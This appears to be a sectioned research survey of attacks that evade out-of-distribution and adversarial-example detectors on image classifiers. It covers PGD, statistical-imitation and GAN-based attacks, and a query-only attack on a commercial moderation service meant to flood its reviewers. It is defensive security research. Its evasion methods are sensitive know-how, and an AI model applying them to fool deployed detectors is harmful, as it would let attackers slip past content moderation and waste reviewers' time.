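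They kept a perturbation budget even though an attacker who can choose any image might not seem to need one. For a meaningful picture, the budget represents the attacker's need to preserve content, such as a recognizable logo. Noise has no such content, so the budget only measures how close a successful attack lies to an arbitrary starting point.

PGD with a budget of at most 8 made an undefended network trained on CIFAR-10 assign nearly every image, whether in-distribution or OOD, to the target class. The mean confidence was at least 0.99 whichever class the attacker chose. On unaltered MNIST digits, the same network had an average confidence of 0.62 in one class and about zero in another, so an attacker who only submitted digits would have had little control over the label.

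They tested two OOD detectors on CIFAR-10 classifiers. One was ODIN, which thresholds a rescaled softmax confidence. The other was the confidence-calibrated classifier, which Lee and colleagues train to spread its probability evenly over all classes on synthetic images near the class boundaries. The table gives the miss rates (%) at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Source of the altered images | ODIN, ε = 8 | Confidence-calibrated, ε = 8 | ODIN, ε = 16 | Confidence-calibrated, ε = 16 |
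|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 46.4 | 97.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 | 74.4 | 47.1 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 42.5 | 98.7 | 45.4 |
| MNIST | 72.6 | 4.6 | 99.8 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 20.9 | 4.2 | 21.9 |

ODIN missed less than 22% of the unaltered images from each source. When the images were perturbed with ε = 16, it missed almost all of them except the noise images. That exception held for the DenseNet used in these tests, but when Sehwag and colleagues repeated the noise attack on a wide residual network, ODIN missed close to 100% of the images.

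The attack on ODIN optimized only for the target label, with no loss term for the detector, which may be why it needed the larger budget. Cross-entropy flattens out once the target's probability is near 1, so the attack gains little from increasing the top logit's lead any further, even though doing so would keep raising ODIN's score. The table counts every image that the detector accepted, whatever its label, so these are not joint success rates.

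The confidence-calibrated classifier held up better. It missed 16.5% of unaltered ImageNet pictures and 11.7% of unaltered VOC12 pictures, and the attack raised both figures to about 47%. Doubling the budget barely changed them. This was the detector whose miss rate stayed well below 100% even with unlimited changes, probably because its gradients are uninformative. Using a smooth approximation to recover the gradients would not help, because the problem lies in the trained network itself rather than in a separate processing step. The 47.5% is therefore better read as a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve than as the detector's true miss rate.

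### The 2019 experiments on adversarial-example detectors

Sehwag and colleagues did build the feature squeezing and MagNet detectors into their attacks. They used stand-ins for the squeezing steps, and for MagNet they added the distance between the image and its reconstruction to the loss. The table gives joint success rates (%) for attacks with randomly chosen target classes. Italics mark attacks that started from in-distribution images.

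| Source of the altered images | MNIST classifier, squeezing | MNIST classifier, MagNet | CIFAR-10 classifier, squeezing | CIFAR-10 classifier, MagNet | ImageNet classifier, squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | *98.1* | *32.3* | 100.0 | 18.0 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.2 | 0.7 | *100.0* | *90.1* | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 99.3 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 92.5 | *85.1* |
| VOC12 | 99.3 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 96.0 |
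| Internet photographs | 98.1 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 85.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 25.0 |

On CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack got every out-of-distribution image past feature squeezing with the chosen label, and up to 97.3% past MagNet. It also got every in-distribution image past feature squeezing, so starting from out-of-distribution images was not essential, though doing so made the required changes smaller. On the MNIST classifier, the average Euclidean size of the change was 5.67 for digits and 2.12 for CIFAR-10 pictures. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the averages were closer, at 1.24 for CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.00 for ImageNet pictures.

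MagNet on the MNIST classifier is the clear exception. It let through about 1% or less of the altered images from every OOD source, even with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale (about 77 on a 0 to 255 scale). MagNet's autoencoder had learned to reconstruct white strokes on a black background, so its reconstruction error on photographs was typically about ten times the threshold. The attack could not bring the error below the threshold and also reach the target label. When Sehwag and colleagues first moved the pixel values towards zero, giving the pictures dark backgrounds like those of MNIST digits, the attack's success rate rose from 0 to as much as 12%.

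So MagNet, though designed to catch tampering, worked here because the images were so unlike the training data. On CIFAR-10 it lost this advantage for photographs, because an autoencoder trained on other photographs can rebuild them quite well. Digits were again the exception, at 18.0%. An attacker facing a reconstruction check would do best to start from an image that resembles the training data in style, even if it belongs to none of the classes.

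The claim that OOD attacks beat both kinds of detector comes from these results. On CIFAR-10, they support it only in the sense that the same method works against each kind separately, because each of the four detectors protected a different classifier. ODIN protected a DenseNet, the confidence-calibrated method a VGG13 network, feature squeezing a wide residual network, and MagNet an "all-convolutional" network. The ImageNet photographs that passed ODIN and those that passed MagNet were therefore altered separately, to fool different networks.

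Sehwag, Sitawarin and colleagues (2019) make a narrower claim in the abstract of *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning*, the version published at a security workshop that November. They present the attack as a threat to OOD detectors and adversarial training, and leave out adversarial-example detectors.

### A commercial moderation service

The 2019 experiments also included a test on a content moderation model that the researchers could only query. The model, offered by the image recognition company Clarifai, returned probabilities for five classes: safe, suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs. The goal was to make the model classify harmless pictures as objectionable. An attacker with many fake accounts could then flood the service with such pictures and waste the time of people who review flagged content.

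Sehwag and colleagues estimated the model's gradients by changing pixels in random groups, which kept the number of queries manageable. They started from 30 images that the model classified as safe, ten each from MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and random noise. The attack made the model classify all 30 as each of the other four classes, with about 3,000 queries on average and a mean confidence of 0.7. In one example with ε = 16, the model's classification of an image changed from "safe" with 0.96 confidence to "explicit" with 0.9 confidence.

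This shows that the attack doesn't require inside knowledge, at least when the service returns its probabilities. It is weaker evidence that the attack fools detectors, since Sehwag and colleagues did not report that Clarifai was running one. A confidence of 0.7 is also well below the near-certain levels that the full-knowledge attacks reached, so a strict confidence threshold might have rejected many of these images.

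### Adversarially trained classifiers and a background class

Instead of adding a detector, a defender can make the classifier itself harder to fool. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained with PGD, a stronger method than the one-step training in the road-sign study. With ε = 8 and random targets, the attack succeeded on 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 100% before the training. It succeeded on 44.9% of ImageNet images, 54.9% of VOC12 images and 87.9% of noise images.

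They attribute the difference to the training data, which included attacks on CIFAR-10 images but none on anything else. Another reason may be that a CIFAR-10 image has a true class for the attack to overcome. The classifier's average confidence was 0.93 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but only 0.52 on noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded on only 5.1% of MNIST digits, even though the classifier's average confidence on unaltered digits was 0.81, lower than on CIFAR-10 images.

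The choice of target class mattered even more than the choice of starting image. When the attacker had to reach the class the classifier considered least likely, the success rate fell from 87.9% to 7.1% for attacks starting from noise, and from 44.9% to 4.9% for attacks starting from ImageNet images. Adversarial training may therefore seriously hinder an attacker who needs one particular label for one particular image, wherever the image comes from.

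The difference was largest for classifiers of handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier succeeded on 1.5% of digits and 97.2% of ImageNet images. Another MNIST classifier was trained with a method that gives a mathematical bound on errors caused by small changes. With a budget of 0.1, attacks on it succeeded on 0.6% of digits and 72.1% of ImageNet images. The bound concerns errors on digits, so the attacks that start from ImageNet images don't refute it.

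As a remedy, Sehwag and colleagues gave the classifier an extra "background" class for OOD images. They added 5,000 images from one OOD source to the adversarial training and taught the classifier to put them in the background class both before and after an attack. An image assigned to this class counts as rejected, so the classifier also acts as an OOD detector. The table shows the percentage of attacks with ε = 8 that still reached a chosen CIFAR-10 class.

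| Background class trained on | ImageNet images | VOC12 images | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background class | 44.9 | 54.9 | 46.3 | 88.6 |
| MNIST | 42.9 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | 7.4 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 0 |
| VOC12 | 15.8 | 32.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Internet photographs | 39.1 | 54.5 | 0.9 | 42.3 |
| All four sources | 8.6 | 31.6 | 1.3 | 0 |

Training on ImageNet pictures cut the success rate of attacks using other ImageNet pictures from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on one background source reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1 percentage point, and training on all four reduced it by 3.1 points. The protection carried over unevenly to sources left out of the training, though Sehwag and colleagues emphasise that it does carry over. A background class trained on internet photographs blocked nearly all attacks from that source but had almost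 no effect on attacks from VOC12.

The protection weakened when attacks used ε = 16, twice the perturbation budget used in training. Attacks from ImageNet pictures then succeeded 39.1% of the time against the classifier whose background class was trained on such pictures. Attacks from VOC12 pictures succeeded 80.2% of the time even against the classifier trained on all four sources. An attacker can choose any source, so the defense's result on its weakest source matters more than its average. Sehwag and colleagues named robustness against all OOD inputs as the main unsolved problem.

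### The 2020 experiments with a joint objective

Song and colleagues, four researchers from the same group, used the weighted sum of classifier loss and detector score to attack six OOD detectors, with ε = 8 and 1,000 images from each source. Besides ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from the class averages, they included:

- Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure, which train the classifier to be unsure about a sample of OOD images.
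- An autoencoder detector, which rejects images with a large reconstruction error. Its autoencoder has the same structure as MagNet's.
- Deep-SVDD, which encloses the features of the training data in a sphere and rejects anything outside it.

The table gives the joint success rates, in per cent, on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The thresholds accepted 95% of ordinary images.

| Detector | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
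|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 58.4 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 99.5 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 99.4 | 45.8 | 35.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.6 | 93.6 | 87.1 | 96.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder | 0 | 88.2 | 82.5 | 99.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep-SVDD | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 59.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.2 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 71.2 | 21.8 |

When the attack started from photographs, between 82.5% and 100% of the images passed the detector and got the chosen label. This is stronger evidence than the 2019 miss rates, because each success is a single image that met both requirements. On an ordinary classifier, getting the chosen label was easier than passing the detector. In most cases the joint success rate equalled the detector's miss rate exactly, so nearly every image that passed the detector also got the chosen label.

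Some of these detectors were weak even without an attack. The autoencoder missed 53.5% of unaltered ImageNet pictures and 93.6% of unaltered internet photographs, so the attacker's main task was to change the label. The Mahalanobis detector is a better test of the attack because it missed only 7.3% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. After the attack, 87.1% of the ImageNet pictures got past it with the label the attacker chose.

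The starting images probably explain the zeros. The autoencoder detector also caught every MNIST digit and every noise image before the attack. Noise is hard to rebuild because no pixel helps predict its neighbours. Suppose the autoencoder returned a plain grey image when given noise whose pixel values typically differ from grey by 50. Changing each value by at most 8 could remove only a small part of that difference.

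For MagNet, however, the 2019 result on noise was the opposite. With the same budget and the same kind of autoencoder, 93.9% of altered noise images got past it on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Neither paper discusses the discrepancy. The experiments used different classifiers, and perhaps different thresholds, either of which could matter. The 0% results therefore shouldn't be treated as a general property of autoencoders. Blocking altered noise also doesn't help much against an attacker who can start from a photograph.

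Song and colleagues also found that detectors can fail badly without any attack. When they replaced the wide residual network with a DenseNet, Outlier Exposure's miss rate on unaltered Gaussian noise rose from 0 to 99.5%. Blurring or geometrically distorting VOC12 and ImageNet pictures raised the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate about fivefold. When the training data was Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ODIN missed every noise image and 86% to 89% of photographs. A high joint success rate is less surprising when the detector depends this much on the network and the data.

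### The trade-off between robustness and OOD detection

Getting the label was the easy part of the attack, so Song and colleagues tried to make it harder by combining the detectors with an adversarially trained classifier. The table compares the two kinds of training, using ImageNet pictures as the OOD images. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Misses on unaltered images, ordinary training | Misses on unaltered images, adversarial training | Joint success, ordinary training | Joint success, adversarial training |
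|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7 | 72.8 | 100.0 | 20.0 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2 | 58.6 | 97.1 | 39.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3 | 46.0 | 87.1 | 41.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1 | 68.6 | 100.0 | 32.5 |
| Autoencoder | 53.5 | 53.5 | 82.5 | 25.6 |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6 | 58.6 | 99.5 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training lowered the joint success rate against every detector, and for ODIN it fell from 100% to 20.0%. But ODIN's miss rate on unaltered images rose from 24.7% to 72.8%, and the other three detectors that rely on the classifier also got much worse. The autoencoder and Deep-SVDD don't use the classifier, so their miss rates on these images stayed the same.

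Most of the improvement came from the classifier resisting relabelling. For example, Deep-SVDD still accepted 96.7% of the attacked ImageNet pictures, but fewer than half of those got the chosen label. The autoencoder accepted 53.5% of the attacked pictures, the same share it accepted without an attack.

An attacker who doesn't care about the label could do better by leaving the image alone. With adversarial training, ODIN missed 72.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures but only 49.2% of the attacked ones, presumably because some of the changes went toward forcing a particular label, which left the classifier less confident. In ordinary use, this system would accept nearly three-quarters of the ImageNet pictures it should reject, even though the joint success rate of 20.0% makes it look fairly safe.

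Song and colleagues trace the trade-off to the classifier's features. They drew a two-dimensional map of the last convolutional layer, in which images with similar features lie close together. CIFAR-10 images formed groups clearly separate from the OOD images after ordinary training but overlapped considerably with them after adversarial training, which makes OOD images harder to detect. But adversarial training hardly changed the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate for MNIST digits and slightly lowered it for internet photographs, to 73.1%, which is still very high.

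Later evidence from a larger network, ResNet-50, fits this pattern. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 OOD detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by different methods. Among versions less accurate than the standard one, OOD detection tended to get worse as accuracy fell, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of these versions had gone through adversarial training, which Krumpl and colleagues say narrows the gaps between logits that many detectors rely on. They tested only unaltered images, so their results don't show how much adversarial training helps against attacks.

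### Larger and newer networks

All the networks in the Princeton experiments were convolutional, meaning they build up features from small patches of the image. The classifiers behind the OOD detectors took images of only 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. The attacks only altered OOD images, which the system should reject, so that it would accept them. *HALO* (2025) distinguishes these from attacks that make a detector reject ordinary images, and notes that a system may face both at once.

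Later tests on larger networks each address part of the same question. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) started from a black image, which is very unlike a photograph. Its attack changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps the change if the target class's probability rises, so it needs only the classifier's output. With up to 50,000 queries per class, the attack succeeded for 96% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes on ResNet-50, with a median confidence of 98%, after changing about 1% of the pixels. It succeeded for every class on ViT-B/16, a newer type of network called a vision transformer.

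Gupta and colleagues then retrained the classifiers with an extra class for such images, much like the background class. With three times as many queries, the attack still succeeded for 94% of classes on ResNet-50 and for all of them on the transformer. The extra class helped against an older attack that evolves whole images of noise, reducing its success rate on ResNet-50 from 96% to 35%. The experiments used no detector and did not limit the size of the perturbation. The results therefore show that newer networks can still classify OOD images with near certainty, but not that these images would pass a detector based on anything other than confidence.

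Tests that do include a detector on newer networks have started from ordinary images. *TriScore* reports joint success rates of 86% to 99% against the OOD detector of the same name on four networks, two of them transformers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) is closer to the Princeton design because it alters ordinary images so heavily that other classifiers do hardly better on them than on noise. On a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a Mahalanobis detector caught 43% of these images when the attack was not designed to evade it. Adding the detector's score to the loss with a weight of only 0.001 cut the detection rate to about zero, and the attack still succeeded every time. With much larger weights, the attack's success rate fell as low as 17%.

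## Attacks that imitate the statistics of ordinary data

An attacker who adds each detector's score to the loss has to know every detector in advance. A more general approach targets an assumption many detectors share, that unwanted inputs produce unusual features inside the classifier. If an altered image produces the same kind of features as an ordinary one, a detector that uses those features has little information to distinguish the two, whether it is designed to detect adversarial examples or OOD inputs.

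*A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, 2020), an early example from medical imaging, added a term to existing attacks to hide an altered scan's features among those of normal scans. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) reports that this lowered the AUROC of two adversarial-example detectors from nearly 1 to below 0.8, with each pixel value changing by at most 1/256 of its range. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fell below 0.2, which means the altered scans usually looked more typical to it than unaltered ones. The attack had pulled their features too close to the average, so a detector could in principle reject them for being too typical.

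In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem with the statistical indistinguishability attack, which imitates the whole distribution of ordinary features. They tested it on both kinds of detector.

### Measuring the difference between two sets of images

The attack relies on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets differ. MMD starts from a kernel, a function that gives any two images a similarity. Kaya and colleagues use

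k(x, y) = exp(−‖F(x) − F(y)‖² / 2σ²)

where F(x) is the list of features of image x at one layer. The similarity is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. MMD compares the similarities within each set with those between the sets:

MMD² = (average within set A) + (average within set B) − 2 · (average between A and B)

Suppose ordinary images have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other, attacked images have 0.70, and the average between the two sets is 0.10. The squared discrepancy is then 0.60 + 0.70 − 0.20 = 1.10. If an attack changes the average among attacked images to 0.62 and the average between the sets to 0.60, the squared discrepancy falls to 0.02. If every attacked image instead had the same, very typical features, their similarity to each other would be 1. With an average of 0.65 between the sets, the squared discrepancy would be 0.30,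 so the set would still look unusual even though each image looked ordinary by itself.

Some detectors use MMD to examine a set of incoming images together. SAMMD, by Gao and colleagues, compares the images' features at the classifier's second-to-last layer with those of known ordinary images, and raises an alarm if the discrepancy is larger than chance would explain. On a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-10, 30 images altered by PGD were enough to trigger the alarm every time.

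### How the attack works

The attacker starts with a batch of 250 ordinary images and picks a random wrong class for each. The next step is to draw a guide set of other ordinary images, which the classifier already assigns to those target classes in the same proportions. The attack then uses PGD to minimise

γ · Σᵢ MMDᵢ(guide set, altered images) + Σⱼ L(xⱼ′, tⱼ)

Here MMDᵢ is the discrepancy at layer i, and L is the cross-entropy loss for classifying altered image xⱼ′ as its target class tⱼ. The MMD term depends on all the altered images, so the attack has to change them jointly. Kaya and colleagues averaged the discrepancy over three guide sets to keep the attack from copying the peculiarities of one. They ran 200 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 7.7 on a 0 to 255 scale.

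Increasing the weight γ makes the attack harder to detect but less successful at changing the label. At γ = 1, every image reached its target class, but SAMMD flagged 20% of sets of 300 images. At γ = 32, 97% of images reached their target class and SAMMD flagged 6% of sets. At γ = 128, the figures were 58% and 0.3%.

Kaya and colleagues first matched features only at the second-to-last layer. SAMMD, which uses features from that layer, then flagged 1% of sets of 100 images, but similar detectors at most earlier layers still flagged 80% to 100% of the sets. When they matched only the fifth layer, detection fell to 3% at that layer but stayed at 100% at the fourteenth.

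An image's closeness to others at one layer only weakly predicts its closeness at a distant layer. Kaya and colleagues measured the distances from photographs of ships to photographs of horses at several layers. The rank correlation between the distances was 0.77 for layers 2 and 5, but only 0.16 for layers 2 and 14. An older attack by Sabour and colleagues alters each image to imitate a single ordinary image. Even when Kaya and colleagues applied this attack to all layers, detectors at individual layers flagged 78% of sets on average.

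When the attack matches a whole set of altered images to ordinary data at every layer, each altered image can resemble different ordinary images at different layers. In one example, the attack caused an image of a candle to be classified as a bow tie. The ordinary image with the closest features was an orange at layer 7, a lampshade at layer 12 and a bow tie at layer 17. When the loss included all layers, the detectors flagged at most 3% of sets of 100 images at any layer.

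### Results against adversarial-example detectors

Most adversarial-example detectors process one image at a time, and Kaya and colleagues tested four of these on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. The density detector, by Feinman and colleagues, flags images whose features are far from those of ordinary images. I-Defender works in much the same way, using a separate statistical model for each class. Odds is the noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues. JTLA compares an image with its nearest ordinary neighbours at every layer.

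The table gives each detector's false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of attacked images. Random guessing would give a rate of 95%. The partial AUROC covers only thresholds with false-alarm rates below 20%, rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5.

| Detector | False alarms, PGD | False alarms, imitation attack | Partial AUROC, PGD | Partial AUROC, imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
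| Density | 40% | 95% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Odds | 56% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The attack most clearly affected the density detector and I-Defender, which both model the features it imitates. JTLA was already close to chance against PGD, so its result adds little. The attack weakened Odds less than the one Tramèr and colleagues tailored to that detector did, so knowing the detector still helps an attacker. The PGD images also had a smaller perturbation budget (0.02), so the comparison is slightly uneven.

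The loss contained no term for any of the four detectors, and all four were tested on the same attacked images. This is better evidence of a shared weakness than four separate attacks would be. But Kaya and colleagues report each detector's result separately, so the share of images that would have passed all four is unknown.

### Results against an OOD detector

For the OOD test, Kaya and colleagues altered photographs of house numbers to imitate CIFAR-10 images. They attacked ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large features at the second-to-last layer before computing the energy score. ReAct missed 19% of the unaltered house numbers, compared with 24% for the energy score alone. The attack raised ReAct's miss rate to 95% with a budget of only 0.01 (about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale).

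At the threshold used, ReAct accepts 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It accepted the altered house-number images at exactly the same rate, as expected if the imitation had worked.

However, Kaya and colleagues don't report which classes the classifier assigned to the house numbers, so the 95% is a miss rate and not a joint success rate. The tests also used different images, altered CIFAR-10 photographs for the adversarial-example detectors and altered house numbers for ReAct. The results show that one method can defeat both kinds of detector and that both rely on features an attacker can imitate, but they don't show that any single image would pass both.

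The same method worked against detectors that warn engineers when incoming data has changed. One such detector always detected when photographs of Boeing 747s replaced those of Boeing 737s. After the attack, it never detected the change, even with 300 photographs. This attack needed no classification loss because the detector did not use the classifier's predictions. The method was equally successful against a second detector, from which it hid artificial snow added to images.

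### Larger sets and unfamiliar classifiers

A detector can still find differences between attacked and ordinary images if it sees enough attacked ones. With 100 to 300 attacked images, single-layer detectors flagged at most 9% of sets across three networks and two datasets, and SAMMD flagged at most 28%. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, Kaya and colleagues gave SAMMD 2,000 attacked images, half to tune its kernel and half to test. It flagged 78% of the test sets, with a false-alarm rate of 4%, while the best single-layer detector still flagged only 27%. A defender would rarely have so many attacked images, and an alarm about a set doesn't identify which of its images were attacked.

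The attack also depends heavily on access to the classifier. When Kaya and colleagues built images on one ResNet-50 and submitted them to another, the share that reached the target class fell from 97% to 46%, and the share of 100-image sets flagged by the best single-layer detector rose from 3% to 84%. Against a VGG-16 network, only 24% of the images succeeded and the detection rate was 89%. The imitation still helped somewhat. The best detector flagged 19% to 60% of 50-image sets, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 99% to 100% for PGD images that changed the label about as often.

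Newer set-level detectors need fewer images. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average of the features and is weak at detecting changes in their spread. Their detector measures that spread directly, along with how much the features vary when random noise is added to each image. On a CIFAR-10 network, it flagged every set of ten PGD images with ε = 4, while SAMMD flagged 29%.

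They then tried an attack based partly on Kaya and colleagues' attack, which lowers the new detector's own score while changing the label. The detector still flagged 82% of sets of ten images and every set of 30. But their PGD attacks took only five steps, compared with 200 in the earlier work, so this was a fairly easy test. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a different detector-aware attack with 200 steps. The detection rate for sets of 50 fell to 44.8%, and a detector that judged images one at a time caught none of them.

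An attacker can also hide altered images among ordinary ones. When 40 of the 50 images in each set were ordinary, the new detector flagged only 35% of the sets, even though the attack was plain PGD.

### Generating an image from scratch

The imitation attack starts with an existing picture and limits how far it can change. An attacker who uses a generative model needs neither the picture nor the limit. For example, a generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. The attacker can search for a code whose image makes the target model give the desired answer.

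Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, did this with generators trained on human faces and on cartoon faces, and attacked classifiers of CIFAR-10 images and of road signs. They look for the latent code z that minimises

L(F(G(z)), t)

where G(z) is the generated image and F gives the classifier's outputs. With full knowledge, the attacker follows the gradient back through both networks for up to 5,000 steps. A query-only attacker sees only the classifier's outputs and searches along one direction at a time, with up to 25,000 queries. Against unprotected classifiers, the average success rate was 97% to 100% with full knowledge and 62% to 97% with queries alone.

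They also tested ODIN, Outlier Exposure and a third OOD defence, ATOM, which trains the classifier on especially hard OOD images and on attacked versions of them. The table gives the joint success rates (%) on a wide residual network, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images.

| Defence | Generated images | CIFAR-10, full knowledge | CIFAR-10, queries only | Road signs, full knowledge | Road signs, queries only |
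|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Human faces | 96.0 | 45.0 | 93.7 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | Cartoon faces | 87.0 | 59.0 | 75.1 | 31.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | Human faces | 44.0 | 35.0 | 73.3 | 7.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | Cartoon faces | 13.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 5.8 |
| ATOM | Human faces | 86.0 | 23.0 | 59.3 | 0.9 |
| ATOM | Cartoon faces | 56.0 | 34.0 | 54.7 | 1.4 |

Without an attack, Outlier Exposure and ATOM missed about 0.1% or less of OOD images, so the full-knowledge results are a severe failure. The query-only attack was much less effective on road signs, where ATOM stopped nearly all attempts. Hu and Pang generated only ten images per target class, so each CIFAR-10 figure is based on 100 images.

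One result suggests that the full-knowledge attack could have been much stronger. Against Outlier Exposure, attacks using cartoon faces succeeded 63% of the time with queries alone but only 13% with full knowledge. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of a faulty attack. In another test, with human faces, a different optimiser raised the success rate from 27% to 49% against Outlier Exposure and from 86% to 99% against ATOM.

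The choice of loss mattered even more. Against ATOM, plain cross-entropy succeeded with only 16% of human faces. The 86% success rate came from a loss that imitates ordinary data at the output layer, by making the classifier's outputs match those for a real image of the target class. A real image usually passes the detector and gets the right class, so copying its outputs helps the attacker both evade the detector and get the target class.

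All three defences judge an image by the classifier's outputs, which an unrelated picture can reproduce. Hu and Pang did not test an adversarial-example detector. A generated face is not an altered version of an existing image, but the search might still leave traces that such a detector could find. *AFLOW* (2023) offers some evidence from adversarial examples made with another type of generative model. Three adversarial-example detectors, including a Mahalanobis detector, were mostly worse at detecting these than examples from earlier attacks.

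### Searching for a detector's worst mistakes

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched for the OOD images that each detector scores as most ordinary. The search used only the detector's score and did not try to control the classifier's answer. It covered three kinds of variation on photographs of house numbers and celebrities' faces: geometric changes (rotating, shifting, scaling and slanting), colour changes, and new images generated with a GAN.

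A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck, so this one sometimes accepts a worse image. At each step, it makes a small random change to the current settings. It accepts the change if the suspicion score falls, and with probability exp(−d) if the score rises by d, which is 37% for a rise of 1. Each search took 2,000 steps and returned the lowest-scoring image it had visited.

Yoon and colleagues describe ten strong detectors but list eleven in their results. Each had an AUROC above 0.93 when separating unaltered images of house numbers from CIFAR-10, the ordinary data. The table shows how five of them performed after each search. Sehwag and colleagues proposed the background-class detector, and CSI uses features that a network learned without class labels.

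| Detector | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Rotation, shift, scale, slant | Colour | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| Background class | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.969 | 0.659 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

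Detectors that performed almost identically on unaltered images had very different weaknesses. ATOM's AUROC stayed at 0.992 under small pixel changes, which its training had covered, but dropped to 0.616 for generated images. The pixel attack used only the detector's score, so an attacker with full knowledge of the detector might have done better. CSI performed well under rotation and colour changes, probably because its training used similar ones. It did much worse on generated celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.484.

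In one of the worst mistakes, the Mahalanobis detector rated a generated house number as more ordinary than all but two of 10,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs. This detector was biased towards pink and cyan images, while another often accepted pictures of blonde women.

Yoon and colleagues then tested each detector on the worst-case images they had found for the others. Images that fooled one detector tended to fool others of similar design, such as those that add OOD images to a classifier's training. The Mahalanobis detector was fooled by images found for many of the others. But Outlier Exposure and CSI, which learn their features in different ways, each detected the worst-case images found for the other.

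Kaya and colleagues found that one set of images weakened four adversarial-example detectors, but all four relied on the same ResNet-50, and the imitation became much easier to detect when the images were given to another network. In both their study and that of Yoon and colleagues, detectors that relied on similar features were more likely to share a weakness. Yoon and colleagues searched against one detector at a time, so a search against Outlier Exposure and CSI together might still find images that pass both.

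## Tests of detectors that combine several signals

An attacker only has to control one number to fool a detector that uses a single score. A detector that measures several properties of an image might be harder to fool, especially if lowering one suspicion score tends to raise another. It might also catch both OOD inputs and adversarial examples, because each could disturb a different property.

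A defender can combine signals in two ways. A stack gives each signal its own threshold and rejects an image if any score crosses its threshold. A fused detector merges the signals into one score with one threshold, so a very ordinary score on one signal can offset a suspicious score on another.

### One score for both jobs

When Lee and colleagues introduced their Mahalanobis detector in 2018, they knew of no detector that worked well on both OOD inputs and adversarial examples, so they tested theirs on both. They used four attacks, all of which targeted only the classifier. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the gradient, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that raises the classifier's loss.

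The detector uses examples of inputs it should reject to learn how much weight to give each layer. The table shows its AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, first when the detector is tuned on the same kind of input it is tested on, then when FGSM images are the only examples to reject.

| Input to detect | Tuned on the same kind | Tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (OOD) | 0.991 | 0.955 |
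| Tiny-ImageNet (OOD) | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| LSUN scenes (OOD) | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.958 | 0.939 |

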